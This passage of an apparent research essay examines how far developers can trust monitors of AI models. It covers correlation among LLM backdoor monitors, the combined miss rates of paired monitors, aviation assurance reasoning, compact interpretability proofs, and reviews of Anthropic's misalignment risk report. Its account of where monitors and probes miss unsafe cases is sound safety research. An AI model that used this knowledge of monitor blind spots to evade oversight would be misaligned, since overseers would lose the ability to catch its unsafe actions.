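Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, measured agreement among 24 language models from nine families, each of which judged whether a Python program contained a hidden backdoor. On programs with backdoors, the suspicion scores of two weak monitors had an average correlation of about 0.18, compared with 0.58 for two competent monitors from different families. If scores follow bell curves, two monitors that each miss 10% of backdoors would both miss about 1.6% of them at the lower correlation and 3.8% at the higher one.

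Jha divides this agreement into a part due to how easy each backdoor is to detect and a part due to the monitors' own errors. Better monitors agreed more because they responded to the same detectable backdoors, while weak monitors often disagreed because they made different errors. Low agreement is therefore a poor reason to choose a pair of monitors. Panels of more skilled monitors improved less on their best member. None of the methods that accounted for correlation selected a panel that beat the single best monitor on new data.

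Choosing monitors from different families did not measurably improve detection either. Monitors from the same family at first appeared to agree significantly more than others, but the difference was no longer significant after Jha added two models to the pool. These results come from models that read code, so probes could behave differently.

A probe and a text monitor are a more promising pair, since they process a case differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that Anthropic's probe and its text classifier tend to make different mistakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe combined with a language model outperformed either one alone, except when the language model was Llama-3.3-70B, which used the most compute of those tested. Such gains show that the errors overlap only partly, but they do not establish that the errors are independent.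 A safety claim needs the share of unsafe cases that both monitors miss at the thresholds in use.

The thresholds also have to change when a second monitor is added. Suppose two monitors like the one in the table must keep their combined false alarm rate to 0.1%. If either can raise an alarm and their false alarms seldom coincide, each can have a false alarm rate of only 0.05%. Each then misses 61% of unsafe tasks, and the pair misses 38% even if their misses are independent. Squaring the 54% that a single monitor misses at 0.1% gives 29%, which is too low because it allows each monitor the full 0.1%.

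If a team tests two monitors on 300 unsafe cases each and bounds each one's miss rate at 1%, the tests support a bound of only about 1% on how often both miss the same case, unless there is evidence that the monitors fail independently. Assuming independence would let the team multiply the two bounds to reach 1 in 10,000. The assumption is tempting because reaching that bound by testing the pair directly would take 30,000 cases.

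### Confidence before the first test

Aviation faces the same shortage of test cases and has an answer to it. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, starts from the requirement that no aircraft of a given type should suffer a catastrophic failure in the type's entire operational life. That life is about a billion flight hours, while engineers can test for about 100,000. After 100,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 100,000 is only about 50%. One way to obtain this figure is to treat every failure rate as equally likely at the outset, which makes the chance of n further clean hours after r of them

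(r + 1) / (r + n + 1).

For a billion further hours, the result is 0.01%.

Testing therefore can't provide enough confidence by itself. Engineers also scrutinise the requirements, design and code, which gives them a probability P that the system contains no faults at all. If a faulty system fails on each demand with probability q, the chance of surviving n demands is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so a system with P = 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of lasting, no matter how long it has to operate.

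Failure-free operation can then add to this confidence. Suppose the system has already survived the first r of the n demands. Its chance of surviving the rest is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^r].

Nobody knows q, so the conservative version of the method uses the value that gives the worst result. A very small q would do little harm, and with a very large q a failure would probably have occurred already, so the worst value is in between. Rushby credits the theory to Strigini, Povyakalo, Littlewood and Zhao.

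If the system has completed a tenth of its demands without failure and P is 0.9, the worst-case chance that it completes the rest without failure is about 93%. That chance falls to 60% when P is 0.5 and 16% when P is 0.1. When P is 0, no amount of failure-free operation guarantees anything. A new type of aircraft enters service in small numbers, so its flight tests can justify the first few months of operation, and those months can then help justify the next.

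For a narrow neural monitor, we can't assume that P, the probability that it has no faults, is well above zero. Rushby points out that confidence in the absence of faults comes from explicit requirements and a visible design, while machine learning supplies only training data. A faultless monitor would have to catch every route to the unsafe behaviour, and engineers have no complete list of routes. For the probes whose error rates developers have published, P is zero because they are known to miss some attacks.

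Rushby also allows for systems whose faults are so slight that they almost never matter. That would be a more realistic standard for a monitor, but the developer would still need a reason to believe that no route has a high miss rate. Reading the whole residual stream provides part of that reason, but the developer would also have to show that the particular probe can detect every unsafe pattern there.

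Clean operation is also harder to observe. People notice when an aircraft crashes, but a monitor that misses an unsafe answer raises no alert, just like one with nothing to report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anyone counting months without a reported failure as evidence of safety would have included those eleven. Further training also changes the system under test, so earlier months may provide little evidence about the updated version.

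Rushby suggests pairing a complex system with a simple monitor that checks explicit safety rules. The underlying theory allows the main system's failure rate to be multiplied by the probability that the monitor has any fault. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 10% chance that the monitor has a fault, the chance of an unprotected failure is at most 1 in 10,000 per demand. This avoids the problem of hard cases, because a monitor with no faults catches them too.

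A rule that a test environment must have no internet connection is a good candidate for such a check, because checking it doesn't require interpreting the model's activations. Anthropic's incidents show that engineers still have to verify that the barrier is in place. A learned probe for deception has no comparably explicit rule to check against.

### What a proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof would remove the need to sample thousands of cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied whether understanding a network's mechanism makes such proofs computationally feasible. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending much more strongly to larger numbers and copying what they attend to.

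There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but is infeasible for a large model. The proofs that need less computation use knowledge of the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
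|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the paths through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but it allows for an error rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 0.08%. A developer relying on it would have to plan for almost 60 times as many errors as actually occur.

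The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. An ordinary ablation might give the unexplained parts average values, but Gross and colleagues give them whatever values do the most damage. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 and ten unexplained components each add 0.15 to that lead or subtract 0.15 from it. If the signs are random, the components overturn the answer about 1% of the time. In the worst case they subtract 1.5 in total, so a proof cannot guarantee the answer without information about how the signs combine.

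In the tiny transformers, the direct path from input to output, which bypasses the attention head, has a negligible effect on accuracy. One proof that used an approximation of this path guaranteed an accuracy of 63%. When Gross and colleagues bounded the remaining error with only a standard matrix decomposition, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. They identify this build-up of unexplained error as a key obstacle to the method.

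A large redundant network contains far more computation that could go unexplained. Backup heads, weak routes and interference between concepts may all have little effect on typical inputs, but a proof about a narrow monitor would have to bound their combined effect. If only the watched neurons were explained, the proof would have to assume worst-case values for nearly the whole network.

Even a tight proof would need a precise statement of what to prove. In the toy task, a program can check whether the answer is the largest number, and every input is equally likely. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a dangerous answer or knows the distribution of future requests. A proof can replace sampling from a stated distribution, but it cannot establish that this distribution matches the requests the model will receive.

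*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a more modest use for compact proofs and cites two later studies that use them. A verifier uses a network's weights and a proposed explanation to compute a worst-case bound on the network's performance. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation. Even if the bound is too loose to support a safety claim, an engineer could therefore use it to measure how much of a small circuit remains unexplained.

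### A claim that rests mostly on limited capabilities

Developers currently combine several kinds of evidence instead of deriving a bound from a monitor. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used eight claims to assess misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely various forms of misalignment are and whether safeguards such as monitoring would prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent such harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

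Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

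The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that relies on models' limited capabilities weakens as models improve, even if the monitors work as well as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development.
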